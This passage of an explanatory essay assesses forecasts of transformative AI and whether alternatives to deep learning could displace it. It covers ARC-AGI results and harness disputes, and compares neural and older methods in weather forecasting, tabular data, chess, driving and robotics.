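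Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised Cotra for giving the anchors wide ranges but treating the halving times for price and algorithms as fixed numbers, even though flexibility mattered most there. Partly for this reason, her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as the current median.

### How much has the evidence since 2020 settled?

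The review gives good support to Cotra's way of measuring progress. Companies built bigger data centres at about the pace she expected, and the gains from better algorithms could still be expressed as a multiple of compute. Many people in 2020 would have disputed both. Alexander's test of the final answer is weaker because it compares 2030 with what many forecasters now believe, and those forecasters have been watching the same trends. Their agreement cannot show that 10³⁴ FLOP, or any other amount, is enough.

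Alexander and Crox also write about AGI, while Cotra's target was a model that could raise economic growth about tenfold. A system could match people at most cognitive tasks well before it had that effect. Researchers do not agree that even AGI has been built. The anchors will remain untested until something clearly meets one of these definitions, or until developers have used the predicted compute without producing it.

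Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a developer has to train a model on, while METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. Alexander argues that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor, since agents can already do tasks that take people seconds and are not yet AGI, but those results don't measure the training horizon. Current models get most of their training from predicting the next token, which has about the shortest horizon there is, and some can now complete tasks that take people many hours. This seems to better support the researchers who told Cotra that learning to predict would account for most of the training compute.

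The evidence is clearer for the smallest anchor, the computation of a human lifetime. Training the largest K2-Horizon model took about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twice Cotra's figure for a lifetime, and nobody regards the model as transformative. After six years of algorithmic progress at Epoch AI's rate, that training is equivalent to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP at 2020 efficiency. This exceeds Cotra's median for the anchor before she adjusted it because companies had not built a transformative system, so the evidence against the anchor has grown since she gave it a weight of 5 per cent.

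Comparisons with animals support the framework less now than they seemed to in 2020, when Cotra counted it in the framework's favour that the best networks seemed less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. She estimates that a mouse has about 10¹² synapses. The largest K2-Horizon model has fewer parameters than that and can write software, though it lacks the skills a mouse needs to survive in the wild. Counting connections is therefore not a useful way to rank the two, which makes it harder to trust an estimate of a transformative model's size based on the size of the human brain.

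Cotra put the probability that the long-horizon anchor's compute, or less, would be enough to train transformative AI at about 80 per cent. If effective compute keeps growing tenfold a year, developers will pass that anchor's median estimate in the mid-2030s. If transformative AI still didn't exist a few years later, that would be strong evidence against her estimate. Slower growth would delay this test, and companies cannot multiply their spending indefinitely. She expected them to stop at about 1 per cent of GDP.

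## What could displace deep learning?

If companies reach the limit of what they can spend before deep learning produces AGI, a method that needs less computation will have a chance to replace it. Several researchers expect deep learning to run into trouble sooner, for reasons unrelated to money, but they disagree about how much has to change. Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton would keep deep networks but train them differently. Gary Marcus and François Chollet would combine them with symbolic programs. Others would start from something else, such as chips that compute with pulses, a copy of a real brain, or the brain's own learning algorithm.

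### When would deep learning count as displaced?

Many of the strongest AI systems already combine a neural network with other methods. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, used one network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning, while a search algorithm looked ahead through the suggested moves. It needed both the networks and the search. DeepMind rated a later version, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185 points on the Elo scale with search and 3,055 without it. That gap means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Earlier Go programs that searched without deep networks only reached the level of strong amateurs.

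A practical way to test whether a system extends deep learning or displaces it is to replace its trained network with the best substitute that is not a neural network. If the system loses most of its ability, it extends deep learning; otherwise, deep learning is dispensable for that task. By this test, AlphaGo extends deep learning, and so do today's coding agents, because the harness runs a tool only after the model selects it.

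DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) is closer to the boundary between deep learning and symbolic AI. A language model proposes extra points and lines to draw in a geometry problem, and a symbolic engine works out what follows from them. The system solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems. It still solved 18 when hand-written rules replaced the language model.

Deep learning sets a network's weights by training, so a network with connections copied from a brain would displace deep learning, even though it would still be a network.

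### LeCun's world models

LeCun, who helped develop convolutional networks, regards large language models as a dead end. He left Meta to build "world models" at his own company, AMI (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). A world model predicts what will happen next, usually as the result of an action.

One of his arguments against language models concerns the way they produce text, one token after another. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

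(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 0.001 and n = 6,000, the chance is about 0.25 per cent. The arithmetic is right, but it applies only if no mistake can be undone. An agent can run its program, see it fail and fix it, which is one reason agents can now finish tasks that take people many hours.

LeCun's other main argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world. Video contains far more, but a network trained to predict every pixel wastes capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves. He proposes a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) instead. One network, the encoder, turns the current view into a vector. A second network takes this vector and a proposed action and predicts the vector of the next view, which can leave out the unpredictable details. To plan, the system uses the second network to predict the results of different action sequences,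 then picks the sequence whose predicted final vector is closest to the vector of a goal image.

Meta trained V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Meta reported that robot arms controlled by the model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new surroundings in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts. This is impressive for so little robot data, though the tasks were much shorter than those that language-model agents complete.

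JEPA models predict an average of the possible outcomes, a weakness that more recent work addresses. HeadTopics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots* describes a method by Randall Balestriero, Kerda Varaku and LeCun. Suppose a boat steers left across a river and a hidden current carries it two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To estimate where a right turn would have taken the boat, the system shifts its prediction for that turn two metres downstream as well. This works over short steps because the effects of the steering and the current each grow in proportion to time, while their interaction grows with the square of time. If the step is ten times shorter, each effect is ten times smaller and the interaction is a hundred times smaller.

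Outsiders know little about AMI's progress. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) cites a September 2026 TechCrunch report that AMI and similar companies keep a great deal secret. But the encoders and predictors in LeCun's published work are deep networks trained by gradient descent, so if he is right, another kind of deep learning will displace language models.

### Sutton's learning from experience

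Sutton objects to language models because of where their training data comes from. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent agent has to learn what will happen. An agent that predicts the result of its own action can find out when it is wrong and adjust. That year, he and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, predicted an "era of experience" in which agents would learn mostly from the consequences of their actions and keep learning throughout their existence.

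Ordinary deep networks are bad at continual learning. Sutton, Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues showed this in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024) by training a network on a long series of tasks, each of which required it to distinguish two kinds of ImageNet picture. Its accuracy fell from about 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, roughly the same as a linear network. Their solution, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a few of the least useful units to random values so that the network always has fresh units to learn with. The rest of the network still learns by gradient descent, so this method too extends deep learning.

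Reinforcement learning already gives agents such as K2-Horizon some experience of the kind Sutton wants, but people still build the environments and decide what counts as success. The start-up Induction Labs has tried to reduce this human work. IBTimes UK's *David Li's AI Experiment Let the Model Choose What to Explore* reports that the company let a model explore a computer's command line freely, and that the model reached up to five times as many different states as one following a fixed policy. Induction Labs then trained a world model on these experiences alone, and claims this world model beat GPT-5.6 Sol at simulating a command line. Simulating a computer well is easier than using one to do a job, however, and no agent that learns mainly in Sutton's way has yet matched the best language-model agents across a wide range of work.

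### Marcus and the promise of hybrids

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks cannot reliably apply a rule to every case it covers. A program that computes x + y works for any two numbers, while a network trained on examples of addition may fail on unfamiliar numbers. He proposes hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, in which networks handle perception and learning while symbolic parts store explicit knowledge and reason with it.

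In 2021 a panel of 17 researchers and other experts convened by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) likewise suggested in *Does it appear “building in how we think” works* that the dominance of deep learning "may be coming to an end". The panel thought neurosymbolic AI might bring the most progress over the next decade. Its example of a successful hybrid was Dr. Fill, which combined deep learning, older AI methods and knowledge of crosswords to win the 2021 American Crossword Puzzle Tournament.

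The panel was right about one limit it listed, that the computation used in the largest training runs could not keep doubling every three and a half months, or growing almost elevenfold a year. By Epoch AI's figures, growth then slowed to 3.6-fold a year, but better algorithms kept effective compute growing about elevenfold. The panel also pointed out that surgeons had performed only a few hundred heart-lung transplants, far too few examples for deep learning. Pretraining on broad data has reduced this problem for tasks that involve text, but models still have few transplants to learn from.

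In 2026, deep learning is more dominant than it was in 2021. The panel's decade runs until 2031, so neurosymbolic systems still have time to catch up, but recent results in mathematics are not encouraging for them. In 2024, two DeepMind systems that paired networks with formal proof software reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, models from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal standard by writing their proofs in ordinary language, without such software. Formal software is still useful for checking proofs that no human has had time to read.

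### Chollet's case for program synthesis

Chollet, who created the Keras software library, gives a more detailed diagnosis in his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*. He describes a deep network as a large curve fitted to data, which can interpolate between examples it has seen. In his view, a language model stores millions of small text-processing routines this way, but it cannot assemble a new one for a truly new problem. For example, he says language models that cannot run code get only about 70 per cent of sums right, and do better with common digits. He does not expect larger models to fix these faults, because he sees them as inherent in curve fitting.

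His alternative, explained in The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*, is for machines to solve new problems as programmers do. In program synthesis, a computer looks for a short program that reproduces a few examples, then runs it on a new case. If 2 becomes 5, 3 becomes 7 and 10 becomes 21, for example, "double it and add one" fits all three. The search is difficult because there are so many candidates. With 50 possible operations, there are 50¹⁰, or about 10¹⁷, ten-step programs. Chollet therefore wants a network to guide the search towards promising programs.

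In SOAR, a system by Julien Pourcel and colleagues, a language model writes programs, improves them over many rounds and then trains on the record of its own search. It solved up to 52 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of Chollet's test, according to ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test. A pure neural network with only 7 million parameters solved about 45 per cent in the same year. Both are far behind the best general-purpose models.

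### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet introduced ARC-AGI-1 in 2019 to measure how well a system deals with novelty. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The two people who tried the private set scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for five years. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, or 87.5 per cent with much more computation. Chollet called this a real breakthrough and guessed that o3 was searching through possible chains of reasoning, much as program synthesis searches through programs. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

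ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and then reach it. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. If a person needs h actions to finish a level and the AI needs a, the AI's score for that level is

(h/a)², up to a maximum of 1

so an AI that takes ten times as many actions as a person gets 1 per cent. At launch, h came from the second-best of ten first-time players. A score of 63 per cent can therefore mean that an AI finished every level but used about 26 per cent more actions than this player, or that it failed many levels completely.

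At launch, the highest score by a leading model was 0.37 per cent, from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.5 per cent after a revision in April. Chollet said that any rapid improvement would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reports that scores then rose to 1.5 per cent with Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2 per cent in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent in September.

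How Astra played is as relevant to Chollet's argument as its score. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra invented a compact notation for each game to record the rules, the positions of objects and its plans. In a separate setup that let it run code, it wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a route finder, added rules for combat and moving patrols, and wrote another program to compare its predictions with what happened.

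Chollet was right that new problems call for new programs, but wrong that a deep network could not write them. Astra built programs for games it had not been shown how to play, and its weights stayed fixed while it did so. Chollet can still argue that size alone did not produce this ability, since developers also changed how they trained models and let them reason at length. But he had blamed the weakness on curve fitting itself, and Astra is still a curve fitted by gradient descent.

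### What the harness dispute leaves open

Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, in which a model carries forward only the notes it writes. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a Provider Adapter harness, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. This table shows Astra's scores at four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
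|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Memory evidently mattered more than the effort setting.

The argument began in July over GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed the model solving all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions. The same two settings, retained reasoning and condensed histories, raised its overall score from 7.8 to 38.3 per cent, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Chollet accepted settings that are available to every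 user of a company's models and were not designed for the test, but he ruled out harnesses that contain knowledge of it.

This is a sensible place to draw the line, because people can put the solution into a harness themselves. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game and zero on an unfamiliar one. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes a "Human Intelligence Harness", into which ARC Prize built as much human insight as it could. That harness scored 95.3 per cent on the public games in April, when the best models scored barely above zero under official conditions. By contrast, DreamTeam, a hybrid whose agents build and revise a runnable model of each game as they play, scored 38.1 per cent on the public games in May.

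Astra's adapter gives the model access to its earlier reasoning, as any human player has, but contains no strategies for the games. ARC Prize still says a future AGI should manage with the Standard harness, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that rival developers cannot use the adapter. This makes the score a poor basis for comparing companies, but it is less of a problem when comparing deep learning with other methods, because the same network chose the actions in both harnesses.

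A harder problem is that developers may have trained their models on similar games. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the model improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. This is the weakness Chollet described, though one private test of one model is limited evidence. Good scores by Astra on games that its developers could not have anticipated would be better evidence against his view than its score of 99.9 per cent.

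Even a perfect result would leave a lot untested, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, which is closer to what the most capable agents would have to do.

### Spiking chips, copied brains and brain-like algorithms

The more radical alternatives have achieved much less. Neuromorphic chips are meant to reduce networks' energy use. Their units send a brief pulse only when there is a signal to pass on, and memory sits next to the circuits that use it, so the chip spends little energy on idle units or on moving data. Intel's Hala Point, a research machine from 2024, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and uses at most 2,600 watts.

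In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Intel's Loihi 2 chip, the type used in Hala Point. They reported that it ran up to three times as fast as a comparable transformer on a small graphics processor, with half the energy. The model had about a thousandth as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model, and its weights came from ordinary deep-learning training. Chips like this could displace graphics processors and still run deep networks. They would help displace deep learning itself only if researchers also found a way to train networks on them that worked better than backpropagation.

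Whole brain emulation would avoid the need to understand intelligence. Researchers would slice and scan a brain, trace its neurons and connections, and run a model of them. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues built a simple working model from it and correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in tasting and feeding. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also omits much of what determines how strongly neurons affect one another and how those strengths change with experience. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but simulating the worm accurately is still difficult.

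A brain emulation would clearly displace deep learning, because its connections would come from a scan instead of training. Building one would still depend on deep learning, since the FlyWire researchers used deep networks to trace the neurons in their images of a fly brain.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, expects researchers to reproduce the brain's learning algorithm without copying any particular brain. His 2022 series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* divides the brain into two parts. One part, the cortex and some related areas, starts with almost no knowledge and learns a model of the world throughout life. The other, the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains inborn drives, such as hunger and an interest in other people, and turns them into rewards that train the first part. Byrnes thinks a machine built this way could master a new field by itself, as human scientists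 do, and doubts that language models ever will. He also expects it to need far less computing power than language models use.

The system Byrnes outlines would address the data gap and the lack of learning after deployment. The brain proves that some such algorithm exists, but we can't tell from it when anyone will find one, and nobody has demonstrated a system of this kind that can compete with current agents. The outline is also close to Legg's 2009 plan to combine a learned cortex with reinforcement learning, which developers have so far carried out with deep networks. Whether Byrnes's version would displace deep learning depends on how the cortex part learned, because a version that used many layers and gradient descent would be another extension of deep learning.

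### What researchers said about scaling

Surveys show that researchers have more doubts about deep learning than its success might suggest. In 2022 Julian Michael and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed that, with the computing power and data that could exist this century, "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" would be enough to "practically solve any important real-world problem or application in NLP". Respondents guessed, on average, that 47 per cent of their colleagues would agree, but only about 17 per cent did.

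The statement is demanding, because researchers had to disagree if they could think of a single important problem that would remain unsolved. The survey also took place before ChatGPT's release and before developers trained models to reason at length.

In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76 per cent chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These answers are more recent, but they too predate the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores. The phrase "current AI approaches" is also vague, and respondents who took it to mean pretraining alone could have answered differently from those who included reinforcement learning and tools.

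Neither survey asked whether something would replace deep learning. The 76 per cent in the AAAI survey is therefore compatible with Metaculus's median forecast of a 95 per cent chance that the first AGI will be based on deep learning. LeCun could answer "very unlikely" to the AAAI's question and still expect the first AGI to consist mostly of deep networks.

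## Where has deep learning replaced older methods, and where has it not?

Deep learning already competes with older methods for particular jobs, and people have often run both on the same task. It has replaced an older method when the people who do the job stop relying on that method, which doesn't necessarily happen when deep learning performs better in a test. Weather forecasting is the best-documented case, because forecasters keep their old forecasts and find out within days whether they were right.

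### Weather

Since the 1950s, weather services have used numerical weather prediction, in which a computer divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves the equations of motion and heat step by step from the current state. Forecasters widely regard the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the best model of this kind. The first neural networks to rival it in broad tests appeared in 2022 and 2023. Google DeepMind reported that one of them, GraphCast, was more accurate than ECMWF's main single forecast on 90 per cent of 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

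ECMWF then built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), which Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues (2025) describe in *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*. The network uses the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict the state six hours ahead. It then feeds each prediction back in as input, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps. The developers first trained it on single steps, using data from 1979 to 2022, and then on chains of up to 12 steps to make it more robust to its own errors. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor. A physics-based forecast needs about 1,000 ordinary processors, according to *AIFS* (2024).

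ECMWF put AIFS into routine use in February 2025. In July it added an ensemble, a set of 51 slightly different forecasts that show how uncertain the weather is. ECMWF (2025) estimated that the ensemble uses about a thousandth of the energy its physics-based equivalent uses. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors were 5 to 15 per cent lower than the IFS's for most variables.

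Wind near the ground is an exception. In *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, Kocsis and Baran (2026) compared the AIFS and IFS ensembles at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025, and the IFS was clearly better at every lead time. Correcting both for systematic errors, as weather services routinely do, removed much of the difference, though the IFS still led at short lead times. Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, also report that the IFS predicted wind better at stations, while AIFS did better on temperature. A wind-farm operator could therefore have good reason to choose a different model from a farmer worried about frost.

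Neural networks have done especially well at predicting hurricane tracks. In 2025 Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, compared forecasts for 13 Atlantic storms. Five days ahead, Google DeepMind's model missed a storm's position by an average of 165 nautical miles, compared with 360 for the main American physics-based model (Jacobs, 2025, *Google's AI weather model is outperforming US supercomputer forecasts this hurricane season*). These figures were preliminary and left out ECMWF's physics-based model, a stronger point of comparison. KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the DeepMind model predicted from the start that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle, while conventional models pointed to southeastern Louisiana.

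The US National Hurricane Center still blends several models, both deep learning and older kinds, and people write the official forecast. One reason is that a single model's predicted path for a storm can change from one run to the next, as an official at the centre explains in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026).

### Record-breaking weather

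Weather warnings matter most when conditions go beyond anything on record, and a network trained on past weather might well fail there. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected the cases in 2020 in which temperature or wind somewhere on Earth broke the local record for that month. They found 162,751 heat records alone, counting each grid cell and time separately. GraphCast and two other networks were mostly more accurate on ordinary days than HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast, but HRES was more accurate on the records at almost every lead time. The networks' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the networks extrapolate poorly beyond their training data.

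Developers trained these networks to minimise squared error, which explains part of the result. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36, 40 or 44 degrees, the best forecast is therefore 40. If the temperature reaches 44 and breaks a record of 42, that forecast is 4 degrees too low, even though no better one was possible. Judging forecasts only on record days also favours a model that always predicts records, because its false alarms are never counted. Statisticians call this the forecaster's dilemma.

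But averaging cannot be the whole explanation. On record days, a forecaster who picked one of the three temperatures at random would have a root mean squared error of 5.2 degrees, compared with 4 for one who predicted their average. So either the networks fell short of the ideal average, as Zhang and colleagues believe, or HRES had some other advantage, such as predicting extremes more readily.

There is good evidence that HRES predicted records more readily than the networks did. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the lead author of the earlier study, compared HRES with three networks on records in 2022. HRES tended to do better on scores that count only the records that occurred, while the networks generally did better on scores that also count false alarms. Most of the networks' errors were missed records,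 and most of HRES's were false alarms. The models differed mainly in how often they predicted records, and less in how well they could tell a likely record from an unlikely one.

These scores also favour some models over others. One penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, which suits a cautious model. Zhang and colleagues had also tried to avoid the dilemma by selecting days on which a model predicted a record, and HRES performed best on that test too. Which kind of error is worse depends on the user. A false alarm does little harm if the response is to open a cooling centre, but a great deal if it is to evacuate a town.

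Newer networks avoid much of this difficulty because they produce ensembles instead of averages. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, tested two of them against the IFS ensemble on heat over land in 2022. Between 39 and 45 per cent of records, depending on lead time, were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble. For WeatherNext 2, from Google DeepMind, the figure was 9 to 17 per cent. They also used the Brier score, the average of

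(p − o)²

where p is the predicted probability of a record and o is 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 30 per cent costs 0.49 if the record falls and 0.09 if it doesn't, so the score counts misses and false alarms alike. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 had a Brier score for records 24 per cent lower than that of the IFS.

Some of this gap comes from a fault in the IFS that is easy to fix. After a standard statistical correction, the IFS missed as few records as WeatherNext 2. But it then predicted too many records, and its Brier score improved by only 14 per cent.

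In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) tested four such networks on forecasts up to ten days ahead. The networks beat the IFS ensemble on heat and cold at almost every lead time, even for temperatures far beyond the old records. Their advantage on wind shrank as the records became more extreme. Results for the IFS differed between this study and the one by Wessel and colleagues. It predicted too few heat records in one and too many of the most extreme ones in the other. The two studies used grids of different sizes and took different datasets as the truth. Van Velthoven and colleagues show that the choice of dataset alone can reverse the ranking of some older models.

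Both studies compared the ensembles only for 2022, so the details could differ in another year. Still, their results make it hard to claim that neural networks in general fail on unprecedented heat. Physics-based models may still have an advantage for wind.

### What weather networks take from physics

AIFS starts each forecast from ECMWF's analysis, an estimate of the current atmosphere that combines observations with the physics-based model, the IFS. AIFS was also trained on past weather that ECMWF reconstructed in much the same way, so it depends on the system it competes with. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that the first version of AIFS made temperature errors up to 20 per cent larger when it started from the analysis produced by an IFS upgrade prepared for 2026. They largely solved the problem by training AIFS further on samples from the upgraded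 system. Some researchers have begun to build networks that forecast directly from observations, which would weaken this dependence.

The developers also had to build some physics in by hand. An early version of AIFS sometimes predicted negative rainfall, or more rain from convection (rising warm air) than from all causes together. Moldovan and colleagues added a final layer that turns negative rainfall into zero and calculates convective rainfall by multiplying the total by a fraction between 0 and 1. Rain forecasts improved substantially, so a little built-in knowledge helped even a network trained on more than 40 years of data.

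AIFS has a grid spacing of about 31 kilometres and the IFS about 9, so the IFS can represent finer detail. In April 2025 Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain on parts of the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the heaviest rain, AIFS more so than the IFS. ECMWF runs the two systems side by side and plans another upgrade of the IFS for 2027. In May 2026 it introduced the second version of AIFS and stopped running pioneering outside networks such as GraphCast (ECMWF, 2026).

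### Tables of business data

A lender's records usually form a table with a row for each borrower and columns for income, age and so on. The older way to predict which borrowers will default is to train a boosted tree ensemble on such a table. This method builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

In 2022 Léo Grinsztajn, Edouard Oyallon and Gaël Varoquaux compared tree ensembles with deep networks on 45 tables, most of them cut to about 10,000 training rows. The trees predicted more accurately, even after the researchers used a lot of computation to tune the networks. Their experiments suggested several reasons. Networks tend to learn smooth functions, but the value being predicted often changes abruptly, for instance at the income below which a bank refuses a loan. Useless columns harmed ordinary networks more than trees. These networks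 also treat a mixture of columns, such as income plus twice the age, the same way as the original columns, whereas trees usually look at one column at a time, which helps because each column means something.

The improved version of TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues published in *Nature* in January 2025, is a transformer trained in advance on millions of artificial tables. A user gives it a table with known answers, together with new rows, and it predicts the missing answers without changing its weights. The developers reported that on tables of up to 10,000 rows, it outperformed in 2.8 seconds a combination of the strongest older methods that they had tuned for four hours.

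Independent comparisons broadly confirm that boosted trees have lost their lead on tabular data. *TabArena* (Erickson and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 51 tables chosen from 1,053. The better deep networks matched or beat boosted trees, as did pretrained models like TabPFN on small tables. TabArena ranks methods by Elo ratings, the system used in chess. It also lets each method combine several tuned versions of itself. *Position* (2026), a critique of benchmark claims, explains that this is essential for showing a method's full strength. In November 2025 the developers of TabPFN reported that a newer version led this ranking and could handle 50,000 rows.

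This advantage is in accuracy on small and medium tables, and firms may have little reason to act on it. TabArena assumes that new rows resemble the old ones, but a lender's customers change with the economy. Many firms also have tables with millions of rows, or need thousands of predictions a second from an ordinary processor, a speed boosted trees can reach. If a network is only "similar" in accuracy, a firm gains nothing by replacing a tree model that already works.

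### A small network in a chess engine

Chess programmers replaced the older method entirely with deep learning. In December 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish, the leading conventional program, winning 28 of 100 games and drawing the rest. AlphaZero ran a large network on specialised processors, but Stockfish's volunteer programmers found a way to get much of the benefit on an ordinary computer.

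Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves and assigns a value to each position it reaches. Until August 2020, it calculated this value with a formula that experts had written from chess concepts and tuned in millions of games. The programmers then added a small neural network, called NNUE, to do the same job. Its inputs are little more than the positions of the pieces. When a knight moves, only a few inputs change, so the program can update the first layer's sums by subtracting the weights for the old square and adding those for the new one, instead of recalculating the sums from scratch.

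The network still roughly halved the speed of the search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. But it judged positions so much better that the program gained at least 80 Elo points, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports. A player with an advantage of d points can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

per game, counting a draw as half a point. An advantage of 80 points gives 0.61, and the gap later grew to about 250 points, which gives 0.81. In July 2023 the programmers removed the old formula, about a quarter of the program's code. Their note, which *Stockfish 2023071120 NNUE for Windows and Linux* (2023) reproduces, calls it "probably the best of its class" but no longer important for the program's strength. They had kept it for three years in the hope that it might still contribute ideas to the network or the search, and it never did.

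Stockfish kept its search when a neural network replaced its old formula for evaluating positions, and the programmers trained the network on values that searches had produced for millions of positions. With the old formula, Stockfish would lose heavily to the current version but would still play far better than any person. Chess programs therefore need deep learning to win computer championships, but they can beat people without it, as Deep Blue did.

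### Driving and robots

Driving needs an agent because, unlike a weather forecast, a car's decision to change lanes affects what happens next. Deep networks took over recognizing pedestrians and traffic lights years ago, and developers now disagree mostly about planning. In the older approach to planning, engineers write right-of-way rules and a formula that adds up penalties for risk, discomfort and delay, and the program chooses the path with the lowest total.

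In 2023 Daniel Dauner and colleagues won a public planning contest, nuPlan, with a mostly rule-based system. In their experiments, learned planners were best at reproducing the path of a human driver, but a simple set of rules was far better at driving a simulated car, where each decision affects what happens next. Small errors take a learned planner into situations that careful human drivers seldom enter, so it has few examples of how to get out of them. By 2024 learned planners had caught up in the same simulator, though some of the best also used rules to check their proposed paths.

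Companies have moved in the same direction. Tesla said in early 2024 that a network had replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code in its driver-assistance software, which still required a person to supervise it. Waymo, whose taxis have no driver, reported in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Waymo says a large network interprets the scene and proposes paths, and a separate layer checks each path before the car follows it. The number of rides shows that this combination works commercially, but not how much worse the cars would drive with an older planner.

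Drone racing provides a cleaner comparison. In 2023 Yunlong Song and colleagues at the University of Zurich flew the same kind of drone with reinforcement learning and with optimal control, which calculates a fast path in advance and then tries to stay on it. The learned policy was faster and coped better with disturbances. The researchers thought this was because they had rewarded it for getting through the gates quickly, so it did not have to keep to a planned path when the air or the motors behaved unexpectedly. A conventional controller still turned the network's commands into motor speeds.

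Most factory robots do predictable work. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, and a typical one repeats motions that an engineer has programmed. If the same part always arrives in the same place, a learned policy offers no advantage and might occasionally miss the part. The case for learning is stronger in warehouses, where a robot has to pick up objects that were not specified in advance.

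### Exact optimisation

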